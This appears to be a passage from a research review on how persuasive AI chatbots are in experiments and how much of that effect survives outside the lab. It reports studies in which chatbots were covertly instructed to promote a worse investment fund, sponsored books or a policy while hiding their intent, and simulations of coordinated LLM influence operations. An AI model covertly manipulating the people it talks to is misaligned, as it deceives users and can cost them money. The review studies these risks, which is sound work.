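The results also differed from one another far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues explained most of the differences with a formula that combined the model, the topic and whether people could reply. But the formula had six adjustable numbers and only twelve results to fit, so it would probably have fit well anyway. Hölbling and colleagues warn about this in the paper.

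An older and broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments on AI and human communicators. According to a summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns*, it found no difference between the two in effects on attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. Neither meta-analysis's average is a good guide to current models, because AI has been more persuasive than both campaign videos and expert human debaters in newer and larger experiments.

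### Signatures and donations

Nearly all of these studies measure only opinions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people to act. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, 8,000 of them in September 2025 and the rest in March 2026. They assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on causes such as proportional representation, the treatment of breeding pigs, facial recognition and child poverty. They instructed the AI to get a signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

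Afterwards the researchers asked everyone, including the control group, whether they wanted to sign the petition. Anyone who said yes had to enter their name and email address on a separate page, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. People could give up at any point, and only those who finished counted as having signed. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

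The first experiment also measured other actions, and the effect looked smaller when the action demanded more of participants. They could let the petition's organisation keep money they had raised or send it to a different charity, at no cost to themselves. The AI increased the share who let the organisation keep it by 11.3 points. When participants could give away part of their own bonus, the AI raised the average gift by 8 pence, or about 5 percent of the bonus. In a tedious task that earned the organisation 3 pence per click, up to 100 clicks, the AI added 2.3 clicks, an effect that was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. The measures use different scales, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is a reason for caution in applying the results to actions that demand far more than a signature.

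The researchers compared versions of the AI to see whether effects on attitudes predicted effects on signatures. The first experiment tested 15 versions, combining each of five models with three kinds of instruction. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

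Correlations across so few versions are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.8. The number of signatures also varied little between strategies, which makes any relationship harder to detect. So the experiments don't establish that the two effects are unrelated.

Of the strategies tested, supplying facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Some strategies produced no detectable change in attitudes but still raised signing by at least 16 points.

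Participants' own reports also suggest that information changes people's minds but that something else gets them to act. The AI versions that people said they learned more from also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment. The correlation between reported learning and signatures was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### What this does to attitude studies

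Studies that measure only attitudes still show whether talking to an AI can change opinions, and the petition experiments found that it affects behaviour too. But attitude studies may be a poor guide to which model, instruction or safeguard most affects behaviour. The 2025 experiments found that information was effective at changing attitudes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's high ranking was also for changing attitudes. A developer might train a model to make fewer dubious claims and find that it changes attitudes less, while its ability to get people to act stays the same.

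Signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so attitude studies may also miss the people most at risk. Someone already convinced that a vaccine is dangerous has little room to move on an attitude scale, so a conversation that prompts him to cancel his child's appointment would barely change his score. Attitude studies can also overstate harm, as when a chatbot changes people's views on a policy but not their behavior.

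The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so a person whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign than one whose opinion didn't. The action also came right after the conversation, took about a minute, and served a respectable cause. Hackenburg and colleagues say the results may not extend to vaccination or diet. They also did not include a group that read a plain written appeal, so it is unclear how much of the 19.7 points required an AI.

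### Experiments in which people lose

Signing a petition to protect trees harms nobody, so researchers who want to observe a loss need a choice with a clearly wrong answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) constructed one in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants decided how much of a fixed income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent at the end, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3 percent at the end. The better fund depended on the amount invested, but for any given amount one fund paid more however the market moved, so a taste for risk could not explain a preference for the worse one.

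Participants chose between two funds, and 64 percent of those who received no advice picked the better one. Others first consulted a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers told the chatbot to promote one of the funds, picked at random, but gave it no arguments or persuasion techniques to use. Among these participants, 87 percent chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 34 percent did when it promoted the worse one.

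For another group, the researchers presented the chatbot as a service of the participant's bank and disclosed that the bank's bonus depended on the choice. This made no detectable difference, and 35 percent chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Human advisers with a £2.50 commission at stake misled fewer people, and 49 percent chose the right fund. People who said they worked as financial advisers were more persuasive than the other human advisers but less persuasive than the AI.

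The losses were real but tiny. By the experiment's formula, someone who invested the maximum in the worse fund lost about 6 pence on average, or 2 percent of the fund's final value. With so little at stake, a participant might reasonably have trusted the chatbot rather than work through the fees. But 2 percent of a £100,000 pension is £2,000, and real savers also struggle to compare fees. The experiment shows that an AI can steer people into a mistake they are unlikely to notice.

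*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz with £10 bonuses for the most accurate players. Players answered 70 percent of questions correctly on their own, 62 percent when a human tried to mislead them and 55 percent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. They knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, and 91 percent of those paired with the AI recognised that it was an AI. The AI's advantage over the human persuaders narrowed by about one point with each question, so people may have been learning to resist it.

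Harm is harder to show in shopping studies, because a book that a chatbot promotes is not necessarily a worse book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22 percent of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 27 percent did. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 61 percent did. Most of the increase therefore came from the persuasion and little from the chat format.

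A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share only to 55 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent lowered the share to 41 percent but made the promotion harder to detect. A persuader may therefore have to give up some influence to stay hidden.

Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar instead of the book. Roughly a third kept the book, whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. After learning which titles were sponsored, about 5 percent of participants in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar, so most who had kept the book didn't feel cheated enough to give it up.

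### Threats inside the lab

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers to please the researcher. This could have happened in Lin and colleagues' study, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A control group that discusses recycling doesn't solve the problem, because its members haven't been given a position to agree with.

Follow-up surveys help a little, since a month later participants have less reason to please the researcher and may not remember what they answered. Measuring real actions helps more, because signing a petition means giving out an email address and receiving a charity's messages, while moving a slider commits them to nothing.

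In studies of advice, people may instead trust the chatbot because they assume a university would not give them a dishonest one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Schoenegger and colleagues warned their players and Greubel and colleagues disclosed the bank's interest. Suspicion can still reduce persuasion in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 study in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

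Participants in these studies are paid for their attention, and the quiz kept players on each question for at least two minutes. This makes an experiment cleaner, because nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has one, but it leaves open how many people would start one unpaid. The British participants talked for longer than they had to, which suggests some real interest, but they had already sat down to do paid surveys.

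Dropout is a small concern for effects measured on the same day. After random assignment, 4.0 percent of participants left the first petition experiment and 2.9 percent left the second, with no sign that the rate depended on the model or strategy. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent left, and the rate differed somewhat between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held, as one would expect with losses this small. If 3.5 percent of the treated group left and none of them had changed their minds, an effect of 10 points would fall to 9.65.

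Follow-up results are more vulnerable to bias from dropout, because participants who return a month later may differ from those who don't. One of Lin and colleagues' referees asked how many had failed to return. Dropout can also bias live experiments. In the investment study, some participants gave up while waiting for a partner. Nobody had to wait for the neutral chatbot, so the groups with human advisers may have ended up with more patient people.

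Some studies ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring whether it changed their views. Hölbling and colleagues caution that such ratings may overstate the real effect, and two of the twelve comparisons in their meta-analysis rely on them. The ChatGPT study on economics kept the two measures separate by testing people's beliefs again before asking them to rate the AI. A rating alone is hard to interpret because readers may rate a message highly for being well written, or because they already agreed with it, without changing their minds.

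## How much of a lab effect survives outside the lab

An AI that moves paid volunteers by 10 points may move the general public by one point, or not at all. The deflator is the fraction of a lab effect that researchers expect to survive in ordinary life. With a deflator of 14 percent, a lab effect of 10 points becomes 1.4 points. Estimates of the deflator vary so widely that choosing one over another can determine whether chatbots look like a cheaper way to win votes than advertising.

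### What changes outside the lab

In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, the political scientist James Druckman calls persuasion research fragmented, with few findings that generalise. He organises it by actors, treatments, outcomes and settings. He includes time in settings, but it matters enough here to count separately. A lab result may therefore fail to carry over because the people, message, outcome, setting or time differs outside the lab.

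People who take paid surveys may be unusually easy to persuade. Before launching their chatbot service, Velez and colleagues had two models argue about basic income with people from Prolific. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. The open conversation at the end of the main study, with registered voters recruited by email, moved opinions by only 0.36. The difference in participants may not explain the whole gap, because the voters had answered a weekly question about basic income for two months, which may have made their views firmer. They were hardly typical voters either, since nearly 5 million invitations produced 4,423 sign-ups.

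The lab and the outside world differ in how much people trust the source and in what else they hear. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, suggests that a chatbot may seem more neutral when people meet it in a scientific study. Outside the lab, people may be more sceptical, and the other side can respond.

Messages in the lab differ from those outside it because researchers usually tell the model to argue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model told to argue for a side shifted people's views much more than one that discussed the topic naturally. The effect also varied with the position argued. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 26 points when it argued for a policy and by 12 when it argued against one, though the two groups started with opposite views.

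A shift in attitude may not lead to action, as the petition experiments showed, and a view on college fees is easier to change than a vote. Most effects also weaken over time. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 60 percent of that shift remained three weeks later.

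The deflator can be low even if no single difference removes most of the effect. If each of the five differences left 70 percent of the effect intact, and they acted independently, only 17 percent would remain after all five.

### Two experiments and a five-week follow-up

Chen and colleagues made the best-known attempt to estimate real-world effects from lab effects. They began with two experiments on a total of 10,417 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in December 2024, had 5,150 participants and was about lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself either as an AI or as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso. Others watched a three-minute video of a real teacher, which the researchers chose because it had been very persuasive in an earlier study. A control group watched an unrelated video.

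The chatbot and the teacher's video were about equally persuasive, moving people by 0.36 and 0.35 points on the average of three five-point questions. Claiming to be Nicole made no detectable difference. Five weeks later, when two-thirds of the participants answered again, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, so about 57 percent had survived. The chatbot's effect on the share of people who supported the lower fees fell from 15.5 percentage points to 6.9, so 45 percent survived by that measure. The rate of decay therefore depends partly on the question and on how researchers score the answers.

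Campaigns seldom get three minutes of anyone's time. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, the minimum wage and access to restrooms for transgender people. Averaged over the three issues, the chatbot and the adverts raised support by almost exactly the same amount. On restrooms, the advert raised support by 9.8 points and the chatbot by 6.0. This experiment had no follow-up, so the evidence on lasting effects comes only from the longer video.

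### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to persuade one voter by each method. The calculation is short:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure ÷ (lab effect × share of it that survives)*

An exposure is one view of an advert or one conversation with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed a lasting lab effect of 5 percentage points for both, roughly the average across the three questions after five weeks. They counted each persuaded person as a vote, although the experiments measured support for a policy.

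The estimate of the surviving share for adverts comes from 12 academics and campaign practitioners, out of 17 who were asked. They were told that the teacher's video had raised support by 16 points in a survey experiment, and they estimated how much of that effect would remain one day after viewing if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14 percent, and answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

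Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 percent, arguing that campaign persuasion often has minimal effects in the real world and that experts overestimate how well they can judge persuasiveness. If 1 percent of a 5-point lab effect survives, the remaining effect is 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. Practitioners estimate that advertising in the 2024 election cost about $50 per thousand views, or about $100 per persuaded voter at that rate.

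To find out what a chatbot conversation costs, the researchers spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks but only 55 conversations, at $3.68 each, including about 5 cents to run the model. Offering a $1 gift card lowered the cost per conversation to $2.64, and recruiting people through Prolific lowered it to $2.39.

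This time they kept the full 5-point effect, or one person persuaded per 20 conversations. On that basis, the three methods cost $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter, all less than the adverts. Hedrih gives the published version's range as $48 to $75.

Many of the Meta conversations were short. Chen and colleagues counted any in which the person typed at least one message, whereas people in the lab typically typed four or five. In the gift-card campaign, 59 percent of people typed nothing. Only 102 people typed a message, but 168 collected a gift card, so at least 66 cards went to people who had typed nothing to the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that participants from Prolific engaged more than those from Meta, and that the estimate may therefore overstate what chatbots can do.

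### The same inputs with the same deflator

Chatbots are cheaper in this estimate because it assumes they keep all of their lab effect outside the lab, while the advert keeps only a hundredth of its own. Chen and colleagues disclose both assumptions and describe the exercise as a way of finding bounds. The estimate is best read as the case most favourable to chatbots, which is reasonable to calculate when assessing a risk. But readers could easily mistake its figures, $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for the advert, for a best guess.

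The first row of the table gives Chen and colleagues' estimate. They did not make the estimates in the other rows, which are recalculated from their inputs.

| Share of the advert's lab effect that survives | Share of the chatbot's lab effect that survives | Advert, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
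| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 1% | 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

A chatbot conversation through Prolific costs $2.39 and an advert view costs 5 cents, so the conversation costs about 48 times as much. If both are equally persuasive in the lab, chatbots are more cost-effective only if they keep a share of their effect outside the lab that is more than about 48 times the share adverts keep. Chen and colleagues assumed it was 100 times. If adverts keep more than about 2 percent of their effect, chatbots cannot be more cost-effective unless they are more persuasive outside the lab than in it.

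The price of adverts also matters. Google's own figures for such adverts are $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, far below the practitioners' $50. At those prices, an advert that keeps only 1 percent of its lab effect costs $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, which is cheaper than the chatbot even under the assumptions Chen and colleagues chose.

Newer models narrow the gap but don't close it. In the benchmarking experiments, AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as a human advocate's video on college fees. If that advantage lasts and conversations cost the same, chatbots would need to retain their effect about 32 times as well as adverts to close the gap. On the minimum wage, where the comparison is less reliable, they would need to retain it about 21 times as well.

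Using the same deflator for adverts and chatbots is arguably unfair to chatbots. Much of the loss the experts expected presumably comes from viewers who look away from an advert, whereas someone typing replies must be giving the conversation some attention. The price of a conversation already includes the cost of reaching everyone who ignored the invitation. So the chatbot's deflator should probably be higher than the advert's. At the experts' median, though, even a chatbot that keeps its whole effect costs more than the advert, at $48 against $7.

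The timing is also mismatched, because the experts estimated what would remain after one day, while Chen and colleagues applied their answer to an effect that had already faded for five weeks. If the experts allowed for some fading on the first day, Chen and colleagues counted that fading twice. This would make adverts look too expensive, and in the rows that apply a 14 percent deflator to both adverts and chatbots, it would make chatbots look too expensive by the same proportion.

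Adverts have an even larger advantage in scale than in price. By YouTube's estimate, a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. With a 14 percent deflator, that is about 294,000 persuaded voters, compared with 21,000 in the original estimate. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and getting them all to chat would yield 770 persuaded voters. Showing the gift-card advert to 130 million Americans might produce 1.1 million conversations and about 8,000 persuaded voters. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw either Meta advert had a real exchange with the chatbot, and the reply rate to the AI texts in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election was about the same.

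### What lab and field comparisons can supply

Twelve experts' guesses about one video are a weak basis for a deflator. A better deflator would come from cases where researchers tested the same kind of persuasion both in a lab and in the field. Political scientists and psychologists have looked for such cases for decades. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments and surveys gave conflicting results on attitude change. Velez and colleagues cite his paper, along with Jerit, Barabas and Clifford's 2013 comparison of lab and field experiments on news media, as evidence that persuasion has larger effects in experiments than in the real world.

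In 2015, Alexander Coppock and Donald Green reviewed social science experiments that had been run in both the lab and the field. They found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of results, so treatments with larger effects in the lab tended to have larger effects in the field too. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how much the effects differ in size. If every field effect were exactly a tenth of the lab effect, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Lab studies could therefore be quite good at showing which message works best and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how many people it would persuade. None of the experiments involved a chatbot, and Coppock and Green warned that their pairs of experiments were not a systematic sample.

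The lowest estimate comes from Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments on American campaigns. They concluded that the best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising affect whom people vote for in a general election is zero. Chen and colleagues cite this analysis to justify their 1 percent figure. If the effect were exactly zero, the cost per persuaded voter would be infinite for any advert.

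That finding concerns the choice between candidates in general elections, where most voters can rely on party loyalty. It is a poor basis for discounting lab effects on opinions about college fees, and a worse one for discounting effects on whether someone buys a food supplement. Kalla and Broockman did find effects when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and measured the result immediately, but those effects faded.

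In-person conversations have sometimes done better. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials from door-to-door canvassing experiments. In one of these, published in 2016, Broockman and Kalla found that canvassing durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers talked to people on their doorsteps, so the result is evidence that a conversation can change attitudes outside a survey. It is unknown whether a chatbot can do the same to someone who didn't ask for the conversation.

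These findings don't support a single estimate of the share of a lab effect that survives outside the lab. That share may be close to zero for adverts about presidential candidates, and could be many times higher for a long conversation about an unfamiliar policy. Since even the field results differ this much, the experts' range of 1 to 60 percent seems less like a failure of expertise.

### When people open the chatbot themselves

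One objection to the cost estimate is that nobody needs to buy conversations any more. Chen and colleagues report that six leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. A company that secretly told its chatbot to favour a policy would pay nothing for exposure, so its cost per persuaded voter would be close to zero if any of the lab effect survived. Velez and colleagues point out that lab studies might even understate the danger, because people may trust a familiar chatbot more and it can repeat its case for weeks.

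Their eight-week experiment is the best test of this reply. The hidden campaign had only about 9 percent of the effect of the single open conversation, with a range of 0 to 19 percent if we count only the uncertainty in the hidden campaign's effect. This ratio is the closest thing to a measurement of how much to discount chatbot effects found in the lab.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the small effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. For those people, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, which is 19 percent of the open conversation's effect. Limited exposure therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and weak persuasion cut the remainder by a factor of about five.

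The persuasion was probably weak because it was brief. When the chatbot brought up basic income, the sentences naming it ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose last opening came within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of exposure was 0.14. But their own behaviour put them in that group, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repetition doesn't seem to have strengthened the effect. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

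Even this much exposure took some effort. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had come across basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end of the study. Other subjects would have offered fewer chances for exposure, since economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

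Data on ordinary use also suggest that few conversations are political. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* put politics at about half a percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot. Only 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20 percent in states with primaries in May. Around the 2024 presidential election, Anthropic found that fewer than 1 percent of conversations touched on elections. By late September 2026, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite, the share was 0.51 percent in the United States, and requests for a voting recommendation made up 0.01 percent. A broader category that includes public policy and social issues reached 5.75 percent.

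Even if only half a percent of chatbot conversations are about elections, the total can still be large. Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million American users who each start one conversation a day. If 0.51 percent of those conversations are about elections, that makes about 1.5 million a month, more than Chen and colleagues' gift-card advert might produce if half of all American adults saw it. The users raised the subject themselves, so the chatbot could argue at length without seeming odd. But people who talk politics with a chatbot are likely to be politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

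Users in the hidden-persuasion group rated the service as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations in each case. They didn't detectably use it less during the experiment. Arguing more openly could give a company more influence, but it would make suspicion harder to avoid. Outsiders could also expose the campaign by sending the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing its answers.

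The reply's point about who pays for exposure therefore holds only for whoever controls the chatbot. A campaign or foreign government that doesn't control one must still buy attention, break into one, or plant material online for chatbots to find. The experiment also doesn't show the most that a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade.

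Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. That conclusion is too strong because outside observers could not see an effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and campaigns that use AI rarely publish what it achieved. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the more defensible argument that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the lab results suggest.

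### Whether adverts and canvassing are the right comparison

Adverts are the right comparison for deciding whether AI gives campaigns a power they couldn't already buy, because a campaign without a chatbot would spend the money on something else. For the same reason, Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have heard nothing.

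A fair comparison would use the adverts that campaigns choose to run. Campaigns can test several and pay to show only the best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) studied this practice in a large archive of campaigns' own experiments. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach matters even more than quality, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

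Comparisons between AI and canvassing can mislead when they mix lab and field effects. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed randomised experiments on petition signing and found that their AI's effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. But some of those other effects were measured in the field, where people were free to ignore the message, while the AI's audience was paid. If only 14 percent of the AI's effect survived outside the lab, it would shrink from 19.7 points to 2.8. Nobody knows whether 14 percent is the right figure for petitions, but comparing a lab effect directly with a field effect assumes that all of the lab effect survives.

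Political advertising is the wrong comparison for fraud and for harm to a chatbot's own users. A campaign needs thousands of people to change their minds a little, whereas a swindler needs only a few victims who lose a lot. Suppose he pays $3.68 per conversation, as Chen and colleagues did on Meta, and fools one person in a thousand. Each victim costs him $3,680, which would be far too much to pay for a vote but leaves him a profit if the average victim loses $10,000.

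## Agent-based simulations

A deflator adjusts the effect of a conversation on the person who had it. It leaves out people who never spoke to the AI but may be persuaded when that person talks to friends or posts online. Lab studies cannot show this spread because they treat each volunteer separately, and secretly trying to persuade a whole town would raise the same objections as the Zurich experiment on a larger scale. An agent-based simulation replaces the town with artificial individuals, or agents, whom researchers can mislead without harming anyone.

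The weakness of these simulations is that the researcher's rules, or a language model, determine how agents respond to persuasion. In one direct comparison, simulated people were several times easier to persuade than the real people whose traits they shared.

### The procedure

Most simulations of persuasion follow the same steps:

1. Create the agents and give each an opinion, often a number between 0 and 1.
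2. Link them in a network that determines who hears whom.
3. Write a rule for how an agent's opinion changes when it hears another agent.
4. Add persuaders, such as a few agents that post constantly and never change their minds.
5. Run the simulation many times, because chance decides who meets whom and a single run may be a fluke.
6. Run it again without the persuaders and compare the averages.

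The difference between the two averages is a treatment effect. The two sets of runs differ only in the persuaders, so the persuaders must have caused it, and internal validity is excellent. External validity depends heavily on the rule in step 3.

### Bounded confidence

A simple and much-studied rule comes from Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000). *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015) traces it to work on farmers who were deciding whether to use less fertiliser and pesticide in exchange for financial aid. Two randomly chosen agents meet. If their opinions, x and x′, differ by less than a tolerance d, each moves towards the other:

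*x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′)*

The number μ, between 0 and 0.5, sets how far two agents move toward each other's opinions. At 0.5, they meet at the midpoint. If their opinions differ by d or more, neither moves, on the reasoning that people who are too far apart don't bother to discuss the matter.

If two agents hold opinions of 0.40 and 0.60, the gap between them is 0.20. With a tolerance of 0.25 and full adjustment, each moves half the gap toward the other, so both end at 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.15, the gap is too wide, and they stay at 0.40 and 0.60 however often they meet.

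The same choice determines what happens to a whole population. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, 2001) started with agents whose opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a tolerance above 0.3, all the agents ended up near the middle. With a lower tolerance, they split into camps that no longer influenced each other. The number of camps was roughly 1/(2d) rounded down, where d is the tolerance, which gives two camps at 0.25 and three at 0.15. The number of agents and the size of each step mostly affected how long this took.

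If the model includes a persuader whose opinion stays at 0.80, an agent at 0.60 with a tolerance of 0.25 moves to 0.70 after one meeting and 0.75 after two, and keeps getting closer. With a tolerance of 0.15, the persuader has no direct effect on that agent. A researcher using the same network and the same message could therefore report that the persuader is powerful or that it is harmless, depending on a tolerance that nobody measured. Deffuant and colleagues varied the tolerance to see its effect, and said there was no reason to suppose that it is the same for everyone.

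Differences in tolerance between agents can matter as much as the average tolerance. Weisbuch and colleagues gave 192 agents a tolerance of 0.2, which would normally produce two camps, and gave the other eight, 4% of the population, a tolerance of 0.4. The eight kept talking to both camps and slowly drew them together, leaving a single camp after about 60 meetings per agent. The outcome also depends on the network. When agents could meet only their four neighbours on a grid, most still reached a consensus at a tolerance of 0.3, but a few isolated extremists remained. In some later versions of the rule, agents whose opinions are far apart push each other further away, so an extreme persuader could drive people in the opposite direction.

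### Agents played by language models

Bounded-confidence models represent an argument only as a number, so a well-argued message and a clumsy one have the same effect. Researchers can use language models to simulate the words as well. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) uses them to study how a few manipulators might polarise a social network.

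Each agent has an opinion from −1 to 1, a stubbornness score and a score for how often it posts. At each step the program picks an agent and prompts a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to write one to three sentences that match the agent's opinion. The post goes to all the agent's followers. For each follower, the program then gives the model the post and the follower's opinion and stubbornness, and the model must return a single number, the follower's new opinion. The prompts printed in the paper include no age, job or life history for the agents.

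The researchers turned two, four or six agents into manipulators. They moved each one to the extreme of the side it already favoured, made it post as often as possible and, in the main version, fixed its opinion. They measured polarisation as the variance of opinions, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and compared it with the same network without manipulators. Averaged over ten runs, polarisation rose faster and further with more manipulators. It rose most when the researchers spread the manipulators across communities on both sides of the issue.

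Defences reduced polarisation, but generally not to the level it would have been without manipulators. Making everyone post more often helped noticeably, because the manipulators no longer dominated the conversation. Moderators who argued against the majority of their neighbours also helped when there were manipulators, but could worsen polarisation when there were none.

Some of the increase comes from the set-up, because the polarisation formula includes the manipulators' own opinions. In a network of 100 agents who all have an opinion of 0, moving three of them to 1 and three to −1 raises the variance from 0 to 0.06 before anyone has read a post. Manipulators whose opinions could change had much less effect. A fixed opinion is a fair assumption for a bot, but the stubbornness assigned to the other agents is harder to justify. The researchers drew it from a bell curve centred on 0.5, and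 it has much the same role as tolerance in the older rule. They also let the language model determine how far an agent with a stubbornness of 0.5 should move. Polarisation still rose with other language models, but by a different amount and at a different speed.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated coordination on a platform with 50 accounts. Ten ran an influence operation that promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter users, and half of them were sympathetic to the candidate. In one version, the operation's agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they reviewed their results every five rounds and agreed on a strategy.

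Agents that knew only the goal directed 82 percent of their re-shares to teammates' posts. This rose to 96 percent when they knew who their teammates were and was 94 percent when they planned together. Knowing their teammates therefore produced about as much coordination as regular planning. If this also holds outside the simulation, running a coordinated campaign may take little more than telling agents who their teammates are.

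In a simulation by Orlando and colleagues, ordinary users re-shared each of the operation's posts 0.75 times on average when its agents knew only the goal, and 1.19 times when the agents planned together. Users did not comment more when the agents planned together, and the operation's audience did not become more varied. Orlando and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, and they point out that using a hashtag need not mean agreeing with it. Every version of the simulation included an operation, so the study compares ways of organising a campaign and cannot show what difference the campaign made. The operation controlled a fifth of all accounts, and each version was run only three times.

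### How researchers check simulations

Realistic posts are weak evidence that agents respond to persuasion as people do. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking the researchers, paid raters or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Language models tend to favour their own output, and untrained people often cannot tell AI text from human text. Computer analysis can usually tell them apart, partly because the agents' text is longer and more polite.

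Larooij and Törnberg instead ask for operational validity, meaning that a simulation is accurate enough for its intended purpose. If the purpose is to study how posts spread, researchers should compare the agents' sharing with real people's sharing, and it hardly matters whether the posts sound human. In about half of the studies, researchers compared some part of the simulation with outside data, but often not the mechanism they wanted to explain.

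Most of the studies also relied on a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a simulation of 100 agents, each with ten interactions at each of 100 steps, requires 100,000 calls to a language model, which cost about $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two assumptions, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs about $5,000. A more capable model cost 20 times as much. The bounded-confidence rule requires only arithmetic, so Deffuant and colleagues could try 250 random starting populations.

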